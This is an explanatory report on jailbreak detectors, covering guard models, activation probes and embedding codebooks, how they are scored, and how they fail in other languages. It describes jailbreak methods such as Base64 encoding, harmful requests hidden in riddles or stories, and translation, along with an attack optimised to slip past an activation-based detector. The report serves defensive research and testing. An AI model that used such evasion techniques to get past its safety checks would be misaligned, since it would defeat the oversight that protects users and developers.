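# How jailbreak detectors perform in other languages, in very long inputs and on models with weakened safety training

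## What is a jailbreak detector, and what does it look at?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Before releasing a model as a public assistant, developers train it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. This refusal training works well on requests that resemble its examples but less well on others, and people have learned to write prompts, called jailbreaks, that exploit this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance".

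A jailbreak detector is a classifier that runs alongside a model (the "protected model") and decides whether a prompt, or a prompt together with its answer, is a jailbreak attempt. Developers add detectors because refusal training doesn't stop every jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still let through about one in twelve.

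*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier classification that groups jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. Others put the request in a form that appeared in the model's general training but hardly at all in its refusal training. The paper's example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A human language with little refusal data also fits this description.

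### Four kinds of input

A detector should pass two kinds of prompt and flag two others. It should pass ordinary benign prompts, such as a question about how photosynthesis works, and benign prompts that contain alarming words. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake and one about Harry Potter's criminal history. The detector should flag openly harmful requests, such as a plain question about how to carry out an SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into a web form), as well as jailbreaks.

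*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a mild example of a jailbreak, a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues point to hydrogen and salt, and a correct solution amounts to instructions for making hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical that stands in for something more dangerous. No single word in the riddle would trigger a keyword filter.

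Detectors have the most difficulty with harmless prompts that look alarming and harmful prompts that are disguised. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for cyber-attack requests at Google DeepMind. One detector, the general language model Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as judge, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.58% of plainly worded attack requests and 20.65% of requests that another model had woven into a story. A detector that needs much less computation, which the team selected for further experiments, also missed 8.58% of the plain requests, but it missed 42.46% of the stories. It missed only 2.41% of prompts in a collection of older, published jailbreak techniques. A detection rate therefore means little without knowing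 which prompts the testers used.

### What detectors read

Researchers classify detectors in several ways. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak safeguards, separates those that screen a prompt before the protected model processes it from those that examine the model during processing. *SelfGrader* (2026) groups earlier methods into internal-feature, classification-based and generation-based ones. The classification below, close to that of Zhang and colleagues, is based on the evidence a detector receives, because a change of conditions can worsen a detector's performance only by changing that evidence or its meaning.

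The simplest evidence a detector can use is the text itself. A guard model is a separate language model or text classifier that labels the text safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard were trained for this purpose. Kramár and colleagues instead sent a general model a fixed set of instructions followed by each prompt, then parsed its reply. Neither approach needs access to the protected model, so a customer who rents a model through an online interface can still put a guard model in front of it.

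A guard model may read the prompt, the answer or both, and the choice affects how well it catches jailbreaks. For example, an answer that calls dangerous reagents "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers against a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. People paid to attack both systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the two-classifier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. The two systems guarded different versions of Claude, though the team did not think this affected the comparison much.

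Embedding comparison also uses only the text. A text encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The detector stores the embeddings of past jailbreaks and of harmless prompts, and flags a new prompt if its embedding is closer to those of the jailbreaks. The operator can cover a new attack by adding its embedding to the store, without retraining anything.

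A probe reads the protected model's activations. The model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe takes the activations from one middle layer, multiplies them by a set of learned weights, and averages over all the tokens:

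score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ) + b

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. A standard function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Instead of averaging across tokens, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, feed only the last token's activations into a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues' detector records how a prompt's nearest benign neighbours change from layer to layer. Other detectors measure how far the activations point along a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse, rather than a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful.

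Probes need little extra computation because the protected model computes its activations anyway. Khatri and colleagues timed theirs at under a millisecond, while a typical answer took 50 to 500 milliseconds. They cite published delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for guard models. But only the developer, or someone who runs a model with openly available weights, can use a probe, because no one else can see the activations.

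Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, since an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. That depends on how much the attacker knows about the model and the detector. Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of both the model and HiddenDetect, a detector that compares activations with a refusal direction. The attacker optimised prompts to jailbreak the model and lower the detector's score at the same time. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, both open models. Someone with only chat access cannot run this optimisation directly, so the result applies mainly to models whose weights are public.

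Detectors can also use gradients and output probabilities. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's internal weights, or in its input, would alter its output. GradSafe computes a new prompt's gradients on a selected group of safety-critical weights and compares them with reference gradients from unsafe prompts, so it needs access to the weights. A perplexity filter needs only probabilities. It uses a language model to measure how unlikely a text is, and it catches the garbled strings that automated attacks tend to produce. Any language model can be used for this, so the filter does not need access to the protected model. *SelfGrader* uses logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token.

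The last kind of evidence is how the model's answers vary when the prompt is changed slightly. SmoothLLM and JailGuard run several altered copies of the prompt and compare the answers. The model can still answer an ordinary question with a few typing errors, but a jailbreak that relies on an exact string of characters may stop working, so the model refuses some of the copies. The operator only needs to be able to send prompts and read answers, but has to run the model several times to check one prompt.

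### Detectors in production

The large developers now combine these methods. In Anthropic's current design, described in January 2026, a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines its output with that of an external classifier to make the final decision. The first stage can have many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its first-generation classifiers.

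Such classifiers also read more than they used to. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page that also covers the newer Opus 5.5, says that the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. Text that someone else wrote, anywhere in a long document, can therefore trigger a flag. When a cybersecurity request is flagged, a less capable model usually answers it.

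OpenAI added its own probes with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls them "activation classifiers". They monitor the two larger models of that family in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has also put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe depends on the protected model in a way that a guard model does not, because every update to the protected model also changes the activations the probe reads.

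### Measuring a detector

Nearly every detector gives each input a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags the input. Two rates describe its performance. Unsafe recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

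Studies set their detection thresholds very differently. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of each existing detector they attacked so that it flagged 5% of benign prompts. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The difference matters because jailbreaks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged prompts are benign.

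Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are jailbreaks. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are correct. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 64% of all its alarms would be correct. For their own detector on Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues highlight an operating point of 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate, which would produce 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones.

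The share of alarms that are right is precision, and the F1 score combines it with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector. In the example with the 1% false positive rate, F1 is 0.15. On a test set with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the same detector at the same threshold would score 0.94. Researchers often use balanced sets, as Zhang and colleagues do, and an F1 from such a set does not show how many false alarms users would see.

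An F1 score also reflects only the prompts used in the test. Khatri and colleagues report 99.1% for their probe on WildJailbreak, but they used only the dataset's plainly worded prompts and left out the adversarial ones. Their 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset, is more informative because they compare it with a published 81.9% for WildGuard, a guard model more than 500 times the size of the probe.

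AUROC measures how well a detector separates unsafe inputs from safe ones, without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to act at some threshold, and AUROC can miss problems that appear there. If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag many more safe inputs. This problem is called threshold drift, and it becomes a concern when the protected model changes.

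Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks when choosing thresholds. They minimised a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate on attacks and 2 for the false alarm rate on attack-like cybersecurity questions. A developer most worried about one kind of misuse may instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced blocks, but it would have lowered recall, whereas retraining aims to make the classifier better at separating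 harmful queries from harmless ones.

### Three changes of conditions

Every rate above was measured on a particular set of inputs and a particular protected model. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or models used to build a detector and those it is later used on. Some shifts are small, as when Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on user traffic from one Google product and tested them on coding prompts from another. This report covers three larger ones: the user writes in another language, the input grows from a few sentences to many thousands of tokens, or a change to the protected model's weights makes it refuse less. An attacker can change the language or length from an ordinary chat window. An attacker needs access to the weights to weaken the model, but a developer can also weaken it by accident while training it for something else.

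The evidence each detector uses suggests which shifts should make it perform worse. The entries in this table are predictions based on how the detectors work, and measurements could confirm or refute them.

| Evidence | Access to the protected model | Another language | Very long input | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, through a guard model | None | Exposed | Exposed | Unaffected if it reads only prompts |
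| Text, through embeddings | None | Depends on the encoder | Exposed | Unaffected |
| Activations | Internal states | Depends on the protected model | Depends on how the probe combines tokens | Exposed |
| Gradients | Weights | Depends on the protected model | Exposed | Exposed |
| Output probabilities | Probabilities, or none if another model supplies them | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed only if they come from the protected model |
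| Behaviour under alteration | Prompts and answers | Exposed where refusals are rare | Exposed, and costly | Exposed |

A detector's performance in other languages depends on which model it relies on to process them. A guard model relies only on its own training, and if it learned to recognize unsafe text mostly from English examples, it may label a translation differently from the original. Embedding comparison should work across languages to the extent that the encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. A probe uses the activations of the protected model, which has usually been trained on far more languages than a small classifier has, but this helps only if a harmful request produces similar activations in each language. A perplexity filter may well raise false alarms on text in languages to which its model assigns low probability.

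Long inputs should weaken any detector that reduces the whole input to one summary. In a probe that averages over tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens in an input of 50,000 contributes a thousandth of the score. A single embedding of the whole text has much the same problem. A guard model can read token by token, but it may limit the length of text it accepts, and it has to find a short request among material unlike its training examples. If a detector works by randomly altering the input, most of its changes to a long document would fall outside the harmful request.

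Of the three conditions, weakened safety training differs most in how it affects each type of detector. A guard model that reads only the prompt receives the same text as before, so it must return the same label. A guard that reads answers will see more harmful ones, but it works the same way as before. Some designs save money by using the protected model itself, with different instructions, as the guard, and whatever weakened the model may also have weakened that guard. Probes and gradient methods take their measurements from inside the model that was changed. Methods that alter copies of the prompt and check whether the model refuses some of them lose their signal if the model no longer refuses any. The detector must also stop openly harmful requests that the model used to refuse by itself and now answers.

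## How well do text classifiers work in languages they saw little of in training?

A guard model that learned from English examples can miss most of the unsafe text in another language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several guard models on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in about 40 languages for testing toxicity detection. WildGuard, which was trained on English data, had an F1 score of 93.9 out of 100 in English, 74.8 in French and 17.3 in Arabic. If every Arabic prompt it flagged was unsafe, it caught about 9% of the unsafe ones.

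Scores drop much less for guard models with multilingual training. Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team's own model, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*), scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. Both still do worse in languages with little training text.

Researchers call a language high-resource if plenty of text exists for training models and low-resource if little does. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity classifiers led by researchers at Meta, reports that a large collection of web pages contains about 428 million documents in German and 280,000 in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. No fixed line separates the two groups. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, count Thai as low-resource, although it is on the list of supported languages for several guard models.

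### Scores by language

Few studies report recall and false positive rates separately for each language. Kumar and colleagues report recall on collections that contain only unsafe text. DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard, caught 93.7% of the toxic texts in an English collection but 0.7% in a Ukrainian one. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 11.5% of toxic Thai tweets, even though *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of Polish safety classifiers, lists Thai among the eight languages that Llama Guard supports. Language probably doesn't fully explain these results. Llama Guard 3 caught only 40% of the toxic English texts, which suggests that its definition of unsafe content is narrower than the one used in these collections. The texts in each language also come from different sources.

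In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as a bank transfer, is safe. They translated only the user's request and kept the action, the agent's history and the correct label the same, so a changed decision had to come from the language of the request or from random variation. To measure the random variation, they also tested English requests with only the spacing changed.

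The type of error varied with the guard's size. Among open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, every large shift was an increase in false positives. Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in the three languages tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change either, but it also made the same decisions when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability isn't evidence of how well it understands other languages.

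The table lists results from these studies. The rows for CREST, a classifier discussed below, show averages across six safety test sets that its developers machine-translated.

| Test and measure | Detector | English | Other high-resource languages | Lower-resource or mixed group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX, F1 | WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | French 74.8, Arabic 17.3 | 37.5 (30 other languages) | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
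| RTP-LX, F1 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | French 49.4, Arabic 46.6 | 46.0 (30 other languages) | Same |
| RTP-LX, F1 | PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | French 89.4, Arabic 84.9 | 78.6 (30 other languages) | Same |
| RTP-LX, F1 | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | French 90.8, Arabic 88.4 | 83.9 (30 other languages) | Same |
| Toxic texts, recall | DuoGuard | 93.7 | Portuguese 74.2 | Thai 9.3, Ukrainian 0.7 | Kumar and colleagues |
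| Toxic texts, recall | Llama Guard 3 8B | 40.0 | Portuguese 53.8 | Thai 11.5, Ukrainian 9.6 | Same |
| Toxic texts, recall | PolyGuard 7B | 85.3 | Portuguese 84.3 | Thai 46.5, Ukrainian 65.2 | Same |
| Six translated sets, F1 | CREST-Base | 83.7 | French 83.4 | Thai 77.7 to Javanese 85.7 | Bansal and Mishra |
| Six translated sets, F1 | CREST-Large | 86.3 | French 86.1 | Icelandic 82.6 to Javanese 86.3 | Same |
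| Agent actions, change in recall | Nemotron Nano 9B | Baseline | German −3.1 | Amharic −7.4 | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
| Agent actions, change in false positive rate | Nemotron Nano 9B | Baseline | German −0.7 | Amharic −1.4 | Same |
| Agent actions, change in recall | Nemotron 3.5 30B | Baseline | German 0.0 | Amharic +1.7 | Same |
| Agent actions, change in false positive rate | Nemotron 3.5 30B | Baseline | German +4.7 | Amharic +5.0 | Same |

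The shifts in the last four rows are small partly because most of the text these guards use to classify an input is still in English. Translating the jailbreak itself removes more of the patterns that a guard learned to detect in training.

The choice of test set affects how large the language gap looks. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a different team, reports PolyGuard scores between 84.1 and 88.9 across languages on PolyGuard's own prompt test. On RTP-LX, PolyGuard's scores range from 74.6 to 91.3 across the ten languages listed separately. PolyGuard's own test is the easier of the two because it is translated from the same English collection that supplied most of PolyGuard's training data.

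Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often they raise false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's paper about a new processor, compares the vendor's guards with public ones in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The vendor's 4-billion-parameter guard came within one F1 point of the Qwen3Guard model of the same size on both prompts and answers, but its false alarm rate was 9.8%, less than half that of Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest rate, 6.8%, but its F1 was 13 to 15 points below that of the vendor's guard in English, and the gap was larger in the other languages.

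### Prompts that mix languages

Some users switch between languages within a sentence, and an attacker can do so deliberately. Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers on a set of harmful prompts in English and on a version that mixes several languages. MD Judge, an older open guard, fell from an F1 of 91.2 in English to 50.0 on the mixed prompts. PolyGuard fell from 94.1 to 88.6, and Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80. Bansal and Mishra report 92.5 for CREST-Large on the mixed prompts.

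Translating the whole text can lower scores more than mixing languages does. On another dataset, Aegis, MD Judge scored 83.0 in English, 74.1 on mixed text and 42.5 on full translations. PolyGuard's scores were 87.9, 85.1 and 83.0. The English words left in a mixed prompt may help the guard classify it, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why the scores fall

Changing a prompt's language can cause errors at every step of classification, from splitting the prompt into tokens to comparing its score with a threshold.

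Classifiers may do worse in these languages partly because of how their text is split into tokens. A tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in its training data. It usually keeps a common English word whole but may break a word from a rarer language into several fragments, and the model has seen few examples of those fragments together. Bansal and Mishra use this to explain why CREST does worse in Icelandic than in other languages with the Latin alphabet. Icelandic words have many endings, which produce more fragments. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by checking whether CREST makes more errors on sentences with more fragments. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not isolate the effect of the writing system because Amharic was their only language without the Latin alphabet.

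A guard's representation of a language depends on the text its underlying model was trained on before guard training. The evidence for uneven pretraining as a cause is stronger but indirect. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, the share of decisions that changed, beyond random variation, rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 3.1 in Turkish and 4.4 in Amharic. Comparisons of model size also suggest that pretraining matters. On RTP-LX, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 1.9 F1 points higher than the 0.6-billion version in English, but 11.7 points higher on average in the 30 languages grouped together. Both versions went through the same safety training, so the larger model's better representation of those languages probably accounts for much of the gain.

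A guard also needs labelled examples to learn which representations are unsafe. Comparing WildGuard with PolyGuard is close to an experiment, because about three quarters of PolyGuard's training data are translations of WildGuard's English data. PolyGuard's F1 is 67.6 points higher than WildGuard's in Arabic and 2.7 points lower in English. The comparison isn't perfect, since PolyGuard also trained on real multilingual conversations and started from a different base model.

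More labelled data in a language does not guarantee a better score. Indonesian made up 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data and French 3.0%, yet the largest version scored 75.3 in Indonesian and 90.8 in French. PolyGuard scored 74.6 in Indonesian, which was not among its 17 training languages. The two guards scored nearly the same in Indonesian despite such different training, which suggests a problem with the Indonesian test items or their labels rather than a shortage of training examples.

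Some harms are specific to a place and rarely appear in translated English data. The Qwen team tested WildGuard on two sets of Chinese prompts. It scored 82.0 on a translated English safety test but 17.8 on politically sensitive prompts that the team had assembled itself. Even PolyGuard, whose training data included Chinese, scored 87.2 on the first set and only 48.3 on the second. Part of this gap reflects policy, because Qwen3Guard's rules include a category for political misinformation that other guards may not share. The results do not show how much of the gap comes from different rules and how much from unfamiliar names and expressions.

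The threshold can turn a modest difference in scores between languages into a large loss of recall. Qwen3Guard labels prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode flags controversial prompts, and its loose mode passes them. Switching the largest version from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 on RTP-LX by 17.3 points in English and by 44.9 in Arabic. Loose mode can only reduce the number of flags, so the drop in F1 must come from missed unsafe prompts. Many Arabic prompts were evidently labeled controversial when their English counterparts were not. An operator who tested loose mode only in English would greatly underestimate the loss in Arabic.

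This is good evidence that a decision rule shared across languages can work worse in some languages than in others. It doesn't show that a separate threshold for each language would fix the problem, because if the scores for safe and unsafe prompts overlap in Arabic, no threshold can fully separate them.

### Separating the causes statistically

The protected models also behave differently across languages, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasons in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They use "guardrails" to mean the refusal behaviour of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Grok, not separate detectors. They sent the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail (315 requests in ten languages) to 61 model configurations, most of which are the same few models at different randomness settings. They collected ten answers to each prompt and had GPT-5.2 judge whether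 the answers were safe.

Their method comes from educational testing. A pupil may fail a question because the pupil is weak or because the question is hard, and item response theory estimates both from the pattern of answers across many pupils and questions. Here the pupils are models, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that model j gives a safe answer to prompt i in language L is:

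P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first inner bracket, θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts that tendency for the language. In the second, β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this particular prompt. α measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

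If α is 1, θ is 2 and the other terms are zero, the model has an 88% probability of answering safely. If the language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and the translation of this prompt adds another 1, that probability falls to 62%. A plain failure rate would show the drop, but not how much of it came from the language and how much from the translation.

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ either, since raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount gives identical predictions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language as fixed points and kept their τ close to zero. For the remaining prompts, the method pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. The complete model predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.940, against 0.888 without τ, so the prompt-specific term captures a real effect. When the researchers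 held out a whole language, the AUROC was 0.875.

Prompts with a large τ were more common in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages. They also tended to involve theft, property crime or weapons rather than abstract harms such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. For example, one translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming a car, and another changed drugging a drink to stealing one. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems or worse in 11%.

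Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ. They found that 12 contained a concept foreign to the culture or a phrase that sounded less threatening there. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate how common this is.

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding explains little of this, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed that it had misunderstood the prompt. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, though fewer of these were from Grok and some were from GPT. The researchers have no tested explanation for this pattern.

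Researchers could apply the statistical method to guard models by replacing "safe answer" with "correct label". The study's estimates for individual models and languages do not apply to guards, because a guard learns from different data and performs a different task. The study also measures only failures on prompts meant to be harmful, so it has no equivalent of a detector's false positive rate. The English results matter to an operator who uses both a model and a guard, because the model may refuse least in a different language from the one where the guard misses the most harmful prompts.

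The mistranslations also affect detector tests, because developers often translate an English prompt and copy its label. If a request to hot-wire a car becomes a request to warm one but keeps the label "unsafe", a guard that correctly allows it is scored as missing an attack. The same error in training data trains the guard to flag a harmless question.

### Training on translated data

Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuard by translating WildGuard's training data into 16 languages and copying the labels. To check whether the labels still applied, they had three annotators judge 50 examples per language. The annotators rated translation quality at 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions had an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that translation rarely removed or added harm, although a sample of 50 examples per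 language could easily miss errors like those in MultiJail. Agreement among the annotators themselves was much lower, at 0.46, which shows that the labels are uncertain even before translation.

Kumar and colleagues also added 430,000 real conversations in many languages, in which sexual content is more prominent and non-violent crime less so. A version of PolyGuard trained only on translations had an average F1 of 85.0 on PolyGuard's translated test, compared with 64.7 for one trained only on real conversations. On other collections, the version trained on real conversations did better, with recall on unsafe texts of 82.3% compared with 79.8%. A version trained on both kinds of data came close to the better result on each test, with an F1 of 83.8 and recall of 81.3%.

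Removing poor translations from the training data helped one version of PolyGuard on some tests and hurt another version, although the researchers had expected such translations to harm training. They suggest, but have not tested, that clumsy text may prepare a classifier for the careless writing in real prompts.

This approach mainly adds work in preparing the data, since the finished guard runs no slower than an English one of the same size. The approach also carries over the categories of the English source. To avoid that, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, used language models to extract rules from local AI regulations and write examples directly in each of 13 language settings. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. The team's own guard had the highest F1 on the resulting test, but they had trained it on data from the same process, which gives it an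 advantage.

### Transfer from a few chosen languages

Labelling or translating data for a hundred languages is expensive, so Bansal and Mishra trained a classifier on only 13. They started from XLM-R, a text encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages. To choose the 13, they translated MultiJail into all 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's sentence embeddings for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They took one or two high-resource languages from each cluster, translated about 30,000 labelled examples into them and trained the encoder to classify text as safe or unsafe.

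The resulting classifier, CREST, does about as well in some languages it never trained on as in its training languages. CREST-Large scored 86.1 in French and Italian, which were not among the 13 training languages, and between 85.6 and 85.7 in Spanish and German, which were. Its average scores in 11 low-resource languages were between 82.6 and 86.3. CREST-Large has about half a billion parameters, and Bansal and Mishra report that it runs more than ten times as fast as large guard models.

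They also tested how much labelled data in the target language helps. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, a classifier trained on Sindhi scored 85.6 and one trained on Hindi scored 86.1. When the encoder can already process a language, labelled examples in a related language seem to work nearly as well as examples in the language itself, at least on translated tests. The choice of training language still matters, however. Across 15 Indian languages, training on Hindi gave an average score of 85.6, while training on Sindhi gave 78.0.

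The evidence for choosing languages by cluster is weaker. In the Indian cluster, classifiers trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and those trained on Chinese scored 82.7. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, the classifiers trained on Chinese were only slightly ahead, at 85.8 to 85.1. Training on both languages worked better than training on either alone in both clusters, so the variety of the training languages may matter as much as their similarity to the target language. A stronger test would compare training on the 13 chosen languages with training on 13 picked at random.

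CREST was also trained on translations and tested mostly on translated text, which favours it just as PolyGuard's own test favours PolyGuard. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of texts with region-specific safety labels, CREST-Large scored 56.8, below the smaller CREST-Base (69.4) and PolyGuard (75.7).

### Translating before classifying

An operator can also translate each prompt into English and then run an unchanged English classifier on it. *Translate, then Detect* compares this approach with classifying the original text, on ten collections of human-written posts and comments in 17 languages. It tests toxicity detection rather than jailbreak detection, and its main comparisons use AUROC.

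Translating text into English and using an English classifier, with the best combination of translator and classifier, beat the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had trained on a different kind of data from the test. When the original-language classifier had trained on data from the same source as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Translation is therefore a good choice for an operator without suitable training data, but a classifier trained on such data usually does better.

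Translation helped more in high-resource languages, where translators are better, which limits its value in the languages where a multilingual classifier most needs help. By contrast, Llama 3.1, a general language model instructed to act as judge, was more accurate on translated text than on the original in six of seven low-resource languages. In those languages, a small English classifier given the same translations was usually more accurate still.

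Translating each prompt before classifying it adds delay and expense. Translation models can also refuse to process toxic text because of their safety training, so the classifier receives a refusal message instead of the prompt. Further training of Llama 3.1 on translation reduced refusals in every language and improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17, mostly those with plenty of data. Detection became worse in some low-resource languages.

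A fluent mistranslation is harder to notice than a refusal to translate. If a translator turns hot-wiring a car into warming one, as happened in MultiJail, even a perfect English classifier will pass the prompt. The protected model still receives the original and may understand it correctly. The operator can reduce this risk by classifying both the original and the translation and flagging the prompt if either looks unsafe, but this produces more false alarms because either classifier can raise one.

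## Do detectors that compare meanings or read activations carry over between languages?

A multilingual guard model needs labelled text in each of its languages, or at least in related ones. Detectors that compare embeddings or read activations might need much less. They rely on the hypothesis that a multilingual model produces similar embeddings and activations for a request and its translation. If so, a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts learned in English should also work in Thai or Swahili.

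For a detector built on English examples to work in other languages, the model has to place a translation close enough to the original that the shift is smaller than the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Otherwise, a translated attack will land among harmless text. If the detector uses one threshold for all languages, harmless prompts must also get similar scores in each. Finally, the attack has to resemble the English examples, a requirement that has nothing to do with language.

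### Comparing prompts with stored attacks

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure test of the hypothesis. Its detector stores a "codebook" of embeddings from 13,811 English attack prompts and learns nothing from any other language. The prompts come from a public collection. The team removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also labelled it unsafe.

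An existing multilingual encoder, BGE-M3, turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. Multiplying two such lists number by number and adding the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones. A new prompt x gets the similarity of its closest match in the codebook C:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C

Here f(x) is the embedding of the prompt and c is a stored embedding. The detector flags the prompt if s(x) is at or above a threshold τ.

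The table below works through an example with a codebook of two attacks and a threshold of 0.70. All of its numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Similarity to stored attack A | Similarity to stored attack B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of attack A, in English | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.88 | Flagged |
| The same prompt in Arabic | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.76 | Flagged |
| Harmless question about why chatbots have rules | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.68 | Passed |
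| Harmful request hidden in a new kind of story, in English | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Missed |
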